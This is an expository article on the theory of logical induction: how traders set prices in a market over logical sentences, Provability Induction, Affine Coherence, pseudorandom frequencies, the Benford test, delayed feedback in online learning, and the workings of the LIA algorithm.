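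For the digits of π, suppose that each sentence's price will stay at 10 cents for a long time before a computation settles it at $0 or $1. Both equations then apply, and the price on day n must approach 10 cents. The separate theorem about sequences without a learnable pattern is needed to show that the prices ever stay at 10 cents, because Preemptive Learning does not establish this.

Provability Induction follows from the first equation because the price of every theorem converges to 1. The least upper bound of φ_n's prices from day n onwards is therefore 1, so P_n(φ_n) must approach 1. But Preemptive Learning does not replace Persistence of Knowledge, which allows only finitely many theorems φ_n in the sequence to drop to 50 cents after day n. Both equations would still hold if infinitely many dropped for a while, as long as infinitely many others did not.

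### Constraints come before truth values

The program prg always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but its output on input n may be very hard to predict. Each of the three sequences "prg(n) = 0", "prg(n) = 1" and "prg(n) = 2" may contain both theorems and refutable sentences, so Provability Induction may not apply to any of them. But exactly one of the three sentences is true for each n, so we can still say something about their prices taken together.

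Take a fixed number k of efficiently computable sequences of sentences, and suppose that for each n the axioms prove that exactly one of the k sentences with index n is true. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the sum of these sentences' prices on day n approaches 1 as n grows.

Suppose the three prices were 50, 40 and 30 cents. A trader could sell one share of each for $1.20. Once the deductive process has shown that exactly one of the sentences is true, the trader owes exactly $1 in every admissible world and has made 20 cents, without knowing what the program outputs. If the prices kept adding up to $1.20, the trader could repeat the trade forever. If they added up to less than $1, the trader would buy all three.

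*Affine Coherence* extends this from sums to other linear relations. Let A_n be a combination such as 1 − φ_n − ψ_n, where a program can write out the sentences and their coefficients in time polynomial in n. The coefficients may depend continuously on the market's prices, but the sum of their absolute values, including the constant term, must stay below a fixed bound. One can evaluate A_n in a world W by inserting 1 for true sentences and 0 for false ones, or in the market by inserting prices. The theorem then states that

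lim inf inf_W W(A_n) ≤ lim inf P_∞(A_n) ≤ lim inf P_n(A_n),

where W ranges over all worlds consistent with the axioms. A matching chain holds for upper bounds. For prg, the combination 1 − "prg(n) = 0" − "prg(n) = 1" − "prg(n) = 2" has the value 0 in every consistent world, so its value in the market on day n must approach 0. Setting A_n = φ_n gives Provability Induction again.

Inequalities work in the same way. Suppose prg(n) is 0 whenever another program, helper(n), reports an error. Then for large n, the price of "prg(n) = 0" on day n is at least about as high as the price of "helper(n) reports an error".

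The middle term in the chain matters for sentences that the axioms leave open. Suppose the market's own axioms are those of pure logic, and let φ_n be the conjunction of the first n axioms of ZFC. Some consistent worlds make φ_n false, so the first term in the chain gives only the trivial lower bound of 0. But if ZFC is consistent, Uniform Non-Dogmatism guarantees that P_∞(φ_n) stays above some fixed ε > 0 for every n. Affine Coherence then implies that the price of φ_n on day n is also about ε or more for large n.

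Prices can satisfy a constraint long before they are individually right. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example with seven sequences of sentences. At each index, exactly three of the seven sentences are true, but it is hard to tell which three. An inductor eventually prices the seven so that they sum to about 3, perhaps at about 43 cents each. If it later finds that one of them is false, that sentence's price falls to 0 and the other six prices have to rise by the same total. A version of Persistence of Knowledge for linear combinations guarantees that the sum stays near 3 throughout.

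Because the coefficients must be bounded, the theorem covers constraints on seven sentences at a time, or on a million, but not on n sentences on day n with a weight of 1 each. If a program's output on input n can be any number from 1 to n, a trader that sells one share of each possibility may appear to owe $n until the deductive process rules out the program having more than one output. The trader's possible losses grow with n, so the argument for three outputs no longer works.

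### Consistency and halting

Provability Induction also applies to sentences about proofs and programs. Take the sentence "there is no proof of a contradiction from the axioms with f(n) or fewer symbols", where f is any computable function. If the axioms are consistent, this is a theorem for every n, like the earlier statement about proofs of n or fewer symbols. The sentence is also short, because it names f and n without writing out the number f(n). *Belief in Finitistic Consistency* states that the sentence's price on day n approaches 1. With f(n) = Ack(n,n), this means that when n is large, an inductor over Peano arithmetic assigns a price near 1 on day n to the sentence that Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction with Ack(n,n) or fewer symbols.

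The guarantee also covers theories stronger than the inductor's own. Peano arithmetic can check any finite list of purported proofs from ZFC. So if ZFC is consistent, then as n grows, an inductor over Peano arithmetic assigns probability approaching 1 to the sentence that ZFC has no proof of a contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols.

Garrabrant and colleagues call these two results unimpressive on their own. An algorithm that treated every theory as consistent until someone found a contradiction would have the same property, but it would also treat inconsistent theories as consistent until then. In a logical inductor, by contrast, for any e.c. sequence of inconsistent theories, the price of "the n-th theory is inconsistent" on day n approaches 1, however long the shortest contradictions are.

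The results on halting follow the same lines. By a theorem of Alan Turing, no program can decide for every program and input whether the program eventually stops. Let m_1, m_2, m_3, … be an e.c. sequence of programs and x_1, x_2, x_3, … an e.c. sequence of inputs. Three theorems then apply in different cases:

- If every m_n halts on x_n, the price of "m_n halts on input x_n" on day n approaches 1.
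- If the axioms prove for every n that m_n never halts on x_n, that price approaches 0.
- If no m_n halts on x_n, whether or not the axioms can prove it, the price of "m_n halts on input x_n within f(n) steps" approaches 0 for every computable f.

Each of these guarantees follows from Provability Induction. Running a program until it stops proves that it halts, and running it for f(n) steps without it stopping disproves the claim that it halts within f(n) steps.

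The Collatz conjecture is an example of the first case. A Collatz sequence starts from a positive whole number, and each step halves the number if it is even or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. According to the conjecture, every such sequence reaches 1. If that is true, the program that starts from n and stops on reaching 1 halts for every n, so the price of "the sequence from n reaches 1" on day n approaches 1 as n grows, whether or not anyone can ever prove the conjecture.

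For the third case, suppose that Goldbach's conjecture is true but unprovable, and that a program searches for a counterexample. The search never ends. As n grows, the probability that an inductor assigns on day n to "the search succeeds within Ack(n,n) steps" approaches 0. But by Non-Dogmatism, the probability it assigns to "the search succeeds eventually" converges to a value above 0.

These theorems do not conflict with Turing's. A market that priced every halting claim at 1 would satisfy the first theorem, but satisfying all three at once is hard. An inductor can do so because each theorem assumes that a quick program can generate a sequence whose members are all of one kind. If a sequence mixes programs that halt with programs that do not, and no quick rule separates them, none of the three theorems applies to the sequence as a whole.

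### How far ahead of day n the guarantee extends

Because Provability Induction holds for every efficiently computable sequence, it also covers the price on day n of an instance whose number grows polynomially in n, such as instance 10n³ + 3. On day 1,000 this is instance 10,000,000,003, though N may be far later than day 1,000.

On day n, a trader also has time to read the prices of the first n² instances and divide its purchases among those priced too low. Affine Coherence allows coefficients that depend on prices in this way, so even the lowest of these n² prices approaches 1.

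Whether the guarantee extends to instance number 2^n depends on how the language writes numbers. In binary, 2^n is a 1 followed by n zeros, so "prg(2^n) is 0, 1 or 2" has only about n more symbols than the source code of prg. A trader can write it on day n, and its price approaches 1. In unary, the same number takes 2^n strokes, so the sentence is distant in length and Provability Induction does not apply to its price on day n. The standard numerals of Peano arithmetic are unary, since they build each number by repeatedly adding 1 to 0.

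Even in a language with unary numerals, a sentence can stay short by describing a large number instead of writing it out. Garrabrant and colleagues name a number with a formula that only that number satisfies. For example, the sentence "for every x, if x = 2^n, then prg(x) is 0, 1 or 2" is short, and so is the same sentence with Ack(n,n) in place of 2^n. Both give e.c. sequences of theorems, so an inductor comes to price even the instance for Ack(n,n) near 1 by day n, provided that the sentence describes the input. The sentence with the number written out is a separate sentence with its own price.

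Only a few very large numbers have such descriptions. Fewer than 2^1000 descriptions are under 1,000 bits long, but 2^9999 numbers have exactly 10,000 binary digits, so almost none of those numbers have a description that short. An inductor can thus have good prices for a few instances far beyond day n, such as those at 2^n and Ack(n,n), without having good prices for most of the instances in between.

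### One sequence at a time

The guarantee never covers all sentences at once, even if we count only those that one can write by day n. Provability Induction gives a day N for each e.c. sequence separately. N can differ from one sequence to another, and since there are infinitely many sequences, there need not be a largest N.

No single N could work for all of them. Let χ_n be the earlier self-referential sentence with the day fixed, "the price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents". Writing it takes only a few more symbols than describing the market and the number n. It is decidable, since one can compute the market's prices for day n. A price below 50 cents makes it true, and any other price makes it false. So on every day, some short, decidable sentence has a price that is at least 50 cents wrong.

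This is compatible with Provability Induction because no quick rule can pick out infinitely many days n on which χ_n is true. If such a rule existed, we could build an e.c. sequence of theorems that contained χ_n on those days and "1+1=2" on all others. The price of χ_n on the chosen days would then approach 1, which is impossible because χ_n is true only when its price on day n is below 50 cents.

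A similar gap exists among the instances of prg. With binary numerals, about 2^n instances have inputs of at most n digits, and a trader has no time to read all their prices on day n. Provability Induction applies to instances chosen by a quick rule that gives one input for each day, such as 2^n + 1, but not if the only way to find the input is to search all 2^n prices for the lowest one.

For a single sentence, the guarantee is weaker still. Garrabrant and colleagues discuss the sentence "prg(32) = 17", which is the 32nd member of the sequence "prg(n) = 17" and the 17th member of the sequence "prg(32) = n". If prg outputs only 0, 1 or 2, every sentence in the first sequence is refutable, as is every sentence in the second except at most one of its first two. The price of the nth sentence on day n must therefore approach 0 in both sequences. But if N is 1,000 for each sequence, these guarantees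 don't constrain the price of "prg(32) = 17" on day 32, when it comes up in the first sequence, or on day 17, when it comes up in the second.

We could place the same sentence later in another sequence, say as member 5,000, but that sequence would have its own N, which might be 6,000. Garrabrant and colleagues hope that a sentence's many connections to such patterns will lead the inductor to price it reasonably before anyone can run the program. Their theorems do not establish this for any particular sentence and day. If a logical inductor prices "prg(32) = 17" at 1 cent on day 32, we can change that single price to 99 cents and the result is still a logical inductor.

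## What is guaranteed when no pattern can be found and answers come late

Provability Induction does not cover the sentences "the Ack(n,n)-th digit of π is a 7", because presumably about one in ten of them is true and the rest are false. A sensible reasoner would give each sentence a probability of about 10 per cent until someone computes the digit. Garrabrant and colleagues trace this idea to Leonard Savage in 1967. Logical inductors do the same if the truth values are unpredictable in a precisely defined sense.

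### Pseudorandom sequences

The digits of π are fixed, so they can look random only to a reasoner who lacks the time to compute them. The theory therefore defines randomness relative to a market and to the quickly computable rules a trader could use to bet against it.

A rule of this kind, called a *weighting*, gives each day n a number w_n between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 means the sentence φ_n counts in full, and 0 means it is ignored. A program must be able to write out the formula for w_n in time polynomial in n, and the formula may depend continuously on the market's prices through day n. The weights must add up to infinity, so the rule never stops counting sentences. "Count every even n" is a weighting. Another ignores φ_n when its price is 50 cents or less, counts it in full when the price is above 51 cents, and raises the weight linearly from 0 to 1 in between.

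Let t_i be 1 if φ_i is a theorem and 0 if it is refutable. A sequence of decidable sentences is *pseudorandom with frequency p* if the weighted share of truths,

(w_1·t_1 + … + w_n·t_n) / (w_1 + … + w_n),

approaches p for every such weighting. For the Ackermann digits and p = 10 per cent, this means that no quick rule can pick out places where sevens are more common or rarer than one in ten. Nobody has proved this about π, so it remains an assumption. Tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p would meet the definition with probability 1.

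If an e.c. sequence of decidable sentences is pseudorandom with frequency p, then P_n(φ_n) approaches p (*Learning Pseudorandom Frequencies*). So if the assumption about π holds, the price of "the Ack(n,n)-th digit of π is a 7" on day n approaches 10 cents. The price of each sentence still converges to $0 or $1, but perhaps long after day n.

Weightings can depend on prices, so whether a sequence is pseudorandom depends on what the market has already computed. A market may use far more computing time than its traders, and by day n it might have computed the digit. It would then price the true sentences near $1 and the false ones near $0, and a weighting that counts only sentences priced above 50 cents would pick out the true ones. The sequence would not be pseudorandom relative to that market, so the theorem would not require its prices to return to 10 cents.

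The proof uses nearly the same trader as the proof of Provability Induction, one that never holds more than one unsettled share in total. Suppose the price is 6 cents or less on infinitely many days, and the trader buys on those days. The amounts it buys form a weighting, so pseudorandomness applies to its purchases, and about 10 per cent of them pay out regardless of which days have low prices. A thousand shares at 6 cents cost $60 and pay about $100. The trader may have a long run of losses first, but it can still exploit the market as long as those losses stay bounded.

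### The Benford test

An earlier paper, *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015), turned the same problem into a test. It considered the sentences "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1", where the arrows stand for repeated exponentiation. With one arrow the number is 3³, or 27. With two it is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987. With three it is a tower of that many 3s, and probably nobody will ever know its first digit.

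All these numbers are powers of 3, and the share of powers of 3 that begin with 1 approaches log₁₀ 2, about 30.1 per cent. This is an instance of Benford's law, under which the leading digit d has frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d). A program passes the *Benford test* if it assigns probabilities within a set time limit and its probability for the n-th sentence approaches log₁₀ 2.

A programmer could pass this test by building in the number 0.30103. The generalized test therefore demands the right frequency on every *irreducible pattern*, a set of decidable sentences whose truth values look like independent tosses of a biased coin. Take the first m sentences of the set that some quick program of k bits selects. The share of theorems among them must differ from p by less than

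c · k · √(log log m) / √m,

with the same constant c for all programs. This margin shrinks to roughly a tenth when m grows a hundredfold. Pseudorandomness in logical induction sets no such rate, since the share of truths only has to approach p eventually.

The 2015 algorithm estimates p by looking for a suitable comparison class. For sentence number N, it tries the values 0, 1/N, 2/N, ..., 1. A value does well if every quick program Y that accepts the sentence can be paired with a short program X that also accepts it, so that the fraction of theorems among the sentences both accept is close to the value. The algorithm counts only sentences it can settle within the time limit, and it allows larger mismatches when Y is long. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that it passes the generalized test.

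"Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test" left open whether any program could pass the Benford test and also have coherent limits on sentences that the axioms leave undecided. It also left open whether its own algorithm's probabilities converge along the chain "ψ", "not not ψ", "not not not not ψ" and so on, where ψ is such a sentence. A logical inductor's limiting beliefs are coherent, and by Affine Coherence its price on day n for the nth sentence in this chain approaches P_∞(ψ). Its prices on the Benford sentences approach 30.1 cents if that sequence is pseudorandom relative to the market.

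### Clusters that defeat averages

In some sequences of sentences that are impossible to predict, the fraction that are true never settles to a stable value. Garrabrant and colleagues construct one from clusters of identical sentences. The first sentence states that the Ack(1,1)-th digit of π is even. The next ten state that the Ack(2,2)-th digit is even, the next hundred that the Ack(3,3)-th digit is even, and so on, with each cluster ten times as large as the last. A reasoner who can't predict these digits should give every sentence a probability of about 50 per cent.

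The first six clusters contain 111,111 sentences, 100,000 of them in the sixth. If the sentences in the sixth cluster are true, at least 90 per cent of the sentences so far are true, whatever the earlier digits were. If they are false, at most 10 per cent are. As long as even and odd digits both keep occurring, the share keeps swinging between these extremes. The reasoner was right to assign each sentence a probability of 50 per cent, but its forecasts look badly calibrated at the end of every cluster.

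The price of sentence n itself matters here, so judging the reasoner by its probabilities for sentence n given the truth values of the earlier sentences may not be enough. The first n − 1 sentences can have 2^(n−1) combinations of truth values, and small errors in that many conditional probabilities could make any price computed from them useless.

### Calibration and bias

A forecaster is *calibrated* if about 80 per cent of the statements to which it gives a probability of 80 per cent are true, and likewise for other probabilities. The *Recurring Calibration* theorem gives a version of this for logical inductors. It covers any e.c. sequence of decidable sentences, on the days when the price of φ_n lies in some range, say between 79 and 81 cents. A continuous weighting again replaces the sharp edges of the range, and its weights must add up to infinity. If the share of true sentences on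 those days converges, its limit lies in the range. If it doesn't converge, it still has a limit point in the range, which is a value it comes arbitrarily close to infinitely often.

Calibration is easy to fake. Suppose a forecaster gives 80 per cent to 100 sentences, of which only 60 are true. It can still appear calibrated by also giving 80 per cent to 100 obvious theorems, because 160 of the 200 sentences are then true.

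*Recurring Unbiasedness* is harder to satisfy in this way. It concerns the average difference between price and truth value,

bias_n = [w_1·(P_1(φ_1) − t_1) + … + w_n·(P_n(φ_n) − t_n)] / (w_1 + … + w_n).

For every weighting of the kind defined above, this bias has 0 as a limit point, and if it converges, its limit is 0. If a quick rule can identify obvious theorems, a logical inductor therefore can't keep assigning them probability 0.8 to improve its average, because a weighting could count only those theorems, and their bias would stay at −0.2.

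Having zero as a limit point is much weaker than converging to zero. Suppose a market prices every cluster sentence at 50 cents, all sentences have equal weight, and the first five clusters are true, the sixth false and the seventh true. The bias is about 0.4 at the end of the sixth cluster and about −0.4 at the end of the seventh. It crosses zero in between, but is within one percentage point of zero on only about 8,000 of the seventh cluster's million days.

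With equal weights, the theorem allows a constant price of 30 cents as well as one of 50 cents, because the share of truths also keeps passing through 30 per cent. If the digits behave like fair coin tosses, the theorem rules out 30 cents under a weighting that counts only the first sentence of each cluster. Half of these sentences are then true in the long run, so a constant price of 30 cents would give a bias that converges to −0.2.

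### Forecasters who gamble on one coin many times

Earlier in 2016, three of the same researchers had met this difficulty in online learning, the branch of machine learning about predicting one outcome after another. In *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) wanted to predict the results of large computations from those of smaller ones. In this setting, answers arrive after ever longer delays, whereas most earlier work had assumed immediate feedback or a fixed limit on the delay. The three researchers studied random outcomes, for which the correct probabilities are well defined.

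The usual measure is *regret*, a forecaster's total loss minus that of the best forecaster in some comparison set. A good method should make the average regret per prediction approach zero. The paper shows that this is impossible in general when delays have no bound. Its example is a series of fair coins. As with the clusters, forecasters must predict the first coin once before seeing the result, the second 10 times, the third 100 times, and so on.

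If the loss is squared error, a forecaster that always says 50 per cent is optimal and loses ¼ on each prediction, or about 27,778 after six coins. A "gambler" that always gives heads 100 per cent loses nothing on heads and 1 on tails. If the sixth coin lands heads, the gambler's total loss is at most 11,111, so the optimal forecaster looks far worse. A gambler that always bets on tails has the same advantage when the sixth coin lands tails. To avoid high regret against both gamblers, a forecaster would have to give the correct side more than 50 per cent on every coin, and with fair coins it will fail infinitely often.

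Giving later predictions less weight solves the problem for these coins, since weights proportional to 1/n make the clusters count about equally. But those weights fail if forecasters must predict the k-th coin 10^(10^k) times. According to the paper, choosing new weights for each environment would amount to building in the right forecaster from the start.

The paper's algorithm, EvOp, compares forecasters only on predictions separated by feedback. For each pair, it builds a test sequence from predictions on which the two differ by more than some margin, adding a new one only after seeing the outcome of the last. A lucky gambler then wins one round per coin instead of 100,000. EvOp scores each forecaster by its worst result against any rival. Each round includes a small allowance in favour of the forecaster being scored, so a rival needs a larger total lead the longer the contest lasts. EvOp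 then copies the forecaster with the best score.

If the list contains an optimal forecaster for some subsequence of outcomes, EvOp's predictions on that subsequence approach the optimal ones with probability 1. The optimal forecaster's score stays bounded, while the score of any forecaster whose predictions keep differing from the optimal ones by a fixed amount gets worse without limit. But if every forecaster on the list is slightly wrong, the theorem gives no guarantee, not even that EvOp will match the best of them. EvOp's probabilities for a statement and its negation are also not guaranteed to add up to 1.

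### Deferral functions and patient weightings

Logical induction uses the same idea of waiting for answers, and expresses the waiting time with a *deferral function* f, which assigns each day n a later day f(n). Some program must compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n), so that a trader has enough time to recognize day f(n) when it arrives. The functions 10n, n² + 1 and 2^n all qualify.

The *Unbiasedness From Feedback* theorem applies to weightings that count only the sentences on days f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on, where f is a strictly increasing deferral function. It also requires that a program can decide the sentence of day f(n) in a number of steps at most proportional to f(n+1), so the answer to each prediction is available at about the time the next one is due. Under these conditions the bias converges to 0, which rules out the endless swings that Recurring Unbiasedness allows.

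Suppose it takes 2^n steps to decide φ_n. The theorem covers predictions on days 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, for example, because each day comes late enough for the previous prediction to have been checked. It would not apply to a weighting that also counted all the days in between.

The theory requires a condition that stops any one cluster from dominating the average. A weighting is *f-patient* if there is a constant C such that, for every n, the weights from day n to day f(n) add up to at most C. With f(n) = 10n, a cluster that starts on day n ends by day 10n, so its total weight is at most C. Equal weights are not f-patient, because the total weight per cluster keeps growing, from 100,000 for the sixth cluster to a million for the seventh.

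The theorem of *Learning Varied Pseudorandom Frequencies* requires unpredictability only under patient weightings. Let p_1, p_2, p_3, … be probabilities that a quick program can write out, possibly as continuous functions of the market's prices. Suppose that for some deferral function f, the weighted average of p_n − t_n approaches 0 under every f-patient weighting. Then the gap between P_n(φ_n) and p_n also approaches 0. With a larger f, fewer weightings are f-patient, so more sequences qualify.

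If the parities of the Ackermann digits behave like fair coin tosses under every patient weighting, the share of true cluster sentences approaches one half under each of these weightings. The price of the n-th cluster sentence on day n therefore approaches 50 cents, even though the unweighted share of true sentences never converges.

The theorem also covers frequencies that change from day to day. Suppose the nth sentence is "the Ack(n,n)-th digit is a 7" when n is odd and "the Ack(n,n)-th digit is even" when n is even. If the digits are unpredictable, the prices on the main diagonal eventually alternate between about 10 and about 50 cents. One-sided versions also hold. If the sentences are true at least as often as the frequencies p_n imply, their prices eventually do not fall far below p_n.

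### How delay slows learning

These theorems hold no matter how late answers come, but late answers slow down the traders used in their proofs. The trader in the earlier example holds one bet at a time, and a bet placed on day n settles on day 2^n. Only four of its bets have settled by day 65,536, and the fifth settles on day 2^65,536.

When all the sentences are theorems, each settled bet is guaranteed to make a profit. On a pseudorandom sequence, the trader also needs enough bets for luck to even out. If one sentence in ten is true, the chance that four random picks are all false is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. A trader that bought them at 6 cents each would then be 24 cents down on day 65,536, even though the price was too low. It might need dozens of settled bets to show a reliable profit.

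EvOp's known time bound has the same weakness, and the 2016 paper on delays says that calling its bounds weak "is an understatement". Suppose the list of forecasters is finite, g bounds the delay before feedback, and h bounds the wait until forecasters next disagree. The time bound then comes from applying h(g(n)) repeatedly, starting from 1, a number of times proportional to the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the accepted chance of failure. If h(g(n)) is 2^n, the successive values are the days on which that trader's bets settle.

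Later work on online learning gives better bounds when fewer answers are missing. For a single learner, *Multi-Agent Online Optimization with Delays* (2020) handles unbounded delays by adjusting the learning rate to the delays observed so far. Its analysis includes a term that grows with the number of missing answers. In the coin example, about nine tenths of all answers are missing just before each large coin's result arrives, so this term grows as fast as the number of predictions. With the two gamblers in that example, no method could avoid regret on that scale.

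A logical inductor may learn faster than the trader with one bet at a time would force it to, because a cleverer trader could profit sooner by reselling its shares, as the trader in the proof of the Convergence theorem does. The sale cancels the purchase in every world, so the trader can bet again without waiting for a proof.

The proof of Unbiasedness From Feedback uses a trader that starts with a notional dollar, stakes a small fraction of its wealth on day f(n), and resells on day f(n+1). By then a quick program can work out whether the sentence is true, so by Affine Coherence the market's price must be close to the right value, even if the deductive process has not yet produced the proof. The trader's wait depends on how long the computation takes, which may be much shorter than the wait for a proof. But reselling helps only if prices move before the proofs arrive. If a market kept each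 underpriced sentence at 6 cents until its proof appeared, this trader would have to wait for the proof too.

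## How the known algorithm sets prices, and why early prices can be arbitrary

The proofs so far use hypothetical traders to show what would go wrong if a logical inductor priced certain kinds of sentences badly. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm, LIA, actually runs such traders. Every day it adds up their orders and searches for prices at which the combined order can gain almost nothing. It does this with three subroutines, MarketMaker, Budgeter and TradingFirm, and a loop that joins them.

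### MarketMaker: prices for a single trader

Suppose the market faces only one trader, whose rule for day n is a formula in that day's prices. MarketMaker receives the formula as input before it sets any prices. It then finds prices at which the day's trade gains at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world, including worlds that contradict the axioms. These limits are 50 cents, 25 cents, 12.5 cents and so on, and over any finite number of days they add up to less than $1. The trader's net worth never reaches $1, so the trader cannot exploit the market.

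Such prices exist because orders vary continuously with prices. Take any list of prices for the sentences in the order. To each price, add the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices, or subtract the number it would sell, and cut the result off at 0 and 1. Adding shares to dollars makes no economic sense, but it gives a continuous map from lists of prices to lists of prices. For k sentences these lists form a k-dimensional cube, and by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem every continuous map from such a cube to itself leaves at least one point unchanged. At that point, one of three things holds for each sentence:

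- The trader orders nothing.
- The trader buys, and the price is already $1.
- The trader sells, and the price is already 0.

A share bought for $1 or sold for $0 cannot make a profit in any world, so neither can the trade.

For example, a trader might order 0.7 − p shares of φ at price p, buying below 70 cents and selling above. Adding the order to the price gives 0.7 for every p, so the fixed point is 70 cents, where the trader orders nothing. A trader that buys one share whatever the price drives the price to $1.

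Prices must be rational, but the fixed point may have irrational coordinates. MarketMaker therefore tries all finite lists of rational prices in some fixed order until it finds one that keeps the gain within the day's allowance under all 2^k combinations of truth values for the k sentences. By continuity, rational prices close enough to the fixed point pass this test, so the search always ends, though it can take an enormous amount of time.

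### Budgeter: a limit on losses

MarketMaker handles one trader, and adding several traders together would not extend its protection to each of them. If one trader gains $1 a day and another loses $2 a day, the pair loses $1 a day, so prices that keep the pair from gaining may still let the first trader exploit the market.

Budgeter solves this by giving a trader a budget of b dollars. In each world admissible on day n, it compares what the new order would lose with what the trader has left, which is b plus the worth of its past trades. If the loss is larger in any of these worlds, Budgeter scales the whole order down until the trader can cover the loss in all of them. Suppose a trader has 30 cents left in its worst world and orders two shares at 40 cents each. It could lose 80 cents, so Budgeter multiplies the order by 30/80, which leaves three quarters of a share for 30 cents. Once the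 original trader's worth has fallen to −b or lower in a world that was admissible that day, Budgeter sets all its later orders to zero.

A trader that never comes close to losing b dollars trades as before. If a trader exploits the market, its losses are bounded by definition, so a copy of it with a large enough budget also exploits the market. The scaled order still depends continuously on the day's prices, so MarketMaker can handle it.

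A copy that runs out of money stops trading for good, even if a later proof shows that its bets were good. In the earlier example, a trader paid 50 cents a day for "1+1=2" and was down $49.50 the day before the proof arrived. A copy with a $49 budget would have stopped by then, while a copy with $50 would have continued and profited. No one can know in advance how much money a good trader will need, so LIA runs each trader with every whole-dollar budget.

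### TradingFirm: one order for all traders

TradingFirm needs a list of all polynomial-time traders, but no program can determine in general which programs run in polynomial time, so the list consists of pairs of a program and a polynomial. Each day, TradingFirm runs each pair's program for as many steps as its polynomial allows. If the program has not output a valid order by then, the pair trades nothing that day. With this cutoff, the list contains only polynomial-time traders and includes each of them at least once.

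Trader number k starts trading on day k. Its copy with budget b has the weight 2^(−k−b), so the firm's order on day n is

F_n = Σ_{k≤n} Σ_{b≥1} 2^(−k−b) · B_n(k, b),

where B_n(k, b) is trader k's order that day after Budgeter has applied a budget of b dollars. The sum runs over infinitely many budgets, but TradingFirm can compute a figure above which no budget could matter yet. All copies with larger budgets place the same order, and it adds their weights in one step.

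These weights act as starting capital. Together, the copies of trader k can lose at most the sum of b · 2^(−k−b) over all b, which is 2^(1−k) dollars. The limit is $1 for the first trader on the list, 50 cents for the second and about 0.2 cents for the tenth. All traders together can lose at most $2, so if any one copy gains without limit, the firm does too.

### The loop

On day n, TradingFirm writes out its combined order as a formula in that day's prices. MarketMaker finds prices at which this order gains at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world, and LIA records them as P_n. The next day, the process repeats with one more trader and one more day of past prices.

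MarketMaker keeps the firm's worth below $1, and losses by the other copies can offset at most $2 of any one copy's contribution to the firm. A copy with weight 2^(−k−b) can therefore gain at most 3 · 2^(k+b) dollars. This limit is $12 for the first trader with a $1 budget and about 7.6 × 10^30 dollars for the hundredth. The limit is finite for every trader and budget, so no polynomial-time trader exploits the market, and LIA is a logical inductor.

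### An example with two traders

Suppose the list begins with trader A, which orders 0.7 − p shares of φ at price p, and trader B, which orders 0.2 − p. No other trader deals in φ, and the deductive process has not settled it. As long as no budget runs short, the weights of A's copies add up to 1/2 and those of B's copies to 1/4. The firm's order for φ from day 2 on is then

½(0.7 − p) + ¼(0.2 − p) = 0.4 − 0.75p,

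which is zero at a price of 53.3 cents. This is an average of 70 and 20 cents in which A counts twice as much as B. If B came first on the list, the price would be 36.7 cents.

MarketMaker's allowance is also loose at the start. On day 1 only A trades. Even at a price of 0, A's weighted order is for 0.35 shares and can gain at most 35 cents, which is within the allowance of 50 cents. Every price from 0 to $1 passes the test, so the first price of φ is whichever one MarketMaker tries first. On day 2 the allowance is 25 cents, and any price between 15 and 90 cents passes. With the allowance for day 10, the prices that pass for the same order would span only about half a cent.

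Suppose that MarketMaker nevertheless finds the exact price every day, starting at 53.3 cents on day 2, when B joins. B sells a third of a share each day and loses 15.6 cents on each sale in worlds where φ is true. After six sales, B's copy with a $1 budget has less than 7 cents left in those worlds, so Budgeter scales down its order on day 8 and stops it from day 9. This halves B's total weight, and the price of φ rises to 60 cents. The price changes without any new information about φ, only because that copy has reached its budget limit in worlds that the proofs have not yet ruled out.

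If φ is then proved, B's losses become certain. Its copies with budgets of $2, $3 and so on stop trading one after another, and the price approaches 70 cents. Neither trader pushes it any higher, so LIA can keep pricing φ at about 70 cents even though it has been proved. The price gets close to $1 only after another trader joins, such as one that buys sentences the deductive process has proved.

### What LIA lacks on an early day

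This can happen because LIA has almost no built-in knowledge of logic or arithmetic. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that if someone numbered the basic sentences of the language, LIA would receive facts from a theorem prover such as "92305 or 19666 is true" and "8517 is false". Budgeter uses these facts, together with the rules for "and", "or" and "not", to decide which worlds are admissible. Everything else reflected in LIA's prices, including every pattern in arithmetic, has to come from traders.

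On day n, at most n traders are active. If the list puts shorter programs first, a typical trader with a program of 100 bits has about 2^100 others ahead of it and starts trading around day 10^30. Before that day, the pattern it exploits affects prices only if an earlier trader exploits it too.

Early prices can violate even the simplest rules of probability. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a market whose prices on day 17 don't yet reflect how "and" applies to two sentences φ and ψ. It might price "φ and ψ" at 0.12 and ψ at 0.01. The usual formula for a conditional probability divides the first number by the second, which gives "φ and ψ" a probability of 1,200 per cent if ψ is true. They therefore cap conditional probabilities at 100 per cent. Despite such early values, conditioning a logical inductor on ψ yields another logical inductor.

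LIA can produce prices like these if the first trader on its list orders 0.12 − p shares of "φ and ψ" and 0.01 − q shares of ψ, where p and q are their respective prices. If no other trader deals in these sentences, the firm's order is zero at exactly 12 cents and 1 cent. Suppose the second trader exploits the mistake by selling 0.1 shares of "φ and ψ" and buying 0.1 shares of ψ for every cent by which p exceeds q. The firm's order is then zero at 7 and 6 cents, and the conditional probability before capping falls from 1,200 to 117 per cent.

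If the same trader is in 17th place instead, its weight is so small that the gap is still almost 11 cents on day 17. It could make up for this by placing orders 32,768 times as large. Budgeter never reduces its trades because they carry no risk, since every admissible world that makes "φ and ψ" true also makes ψ true. A trader that has to take risks cannot compensate in this way, because in 17th place it can lose no more than 2^(−16) dollars, about 0.0015 cents, before all its copies have stopped. The order of the list therefore matters most for sentences where traders must bet before they can be sure, which includes most sentences that are distant in proof.

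### Sentences outside the table

MarketMaker sets prices only for sentences in the firm's order, so each day's table is finite and every sentence outside it has price 0. If no active trader deals in Goldbach's conjecture or its negation, LIA prices both at 0. These zeros are default values for missing entries, not estimates of how likely the conjecture is. The two prices cannot both stay at 0, because Limit Coherence requires their limits to add up to 1.

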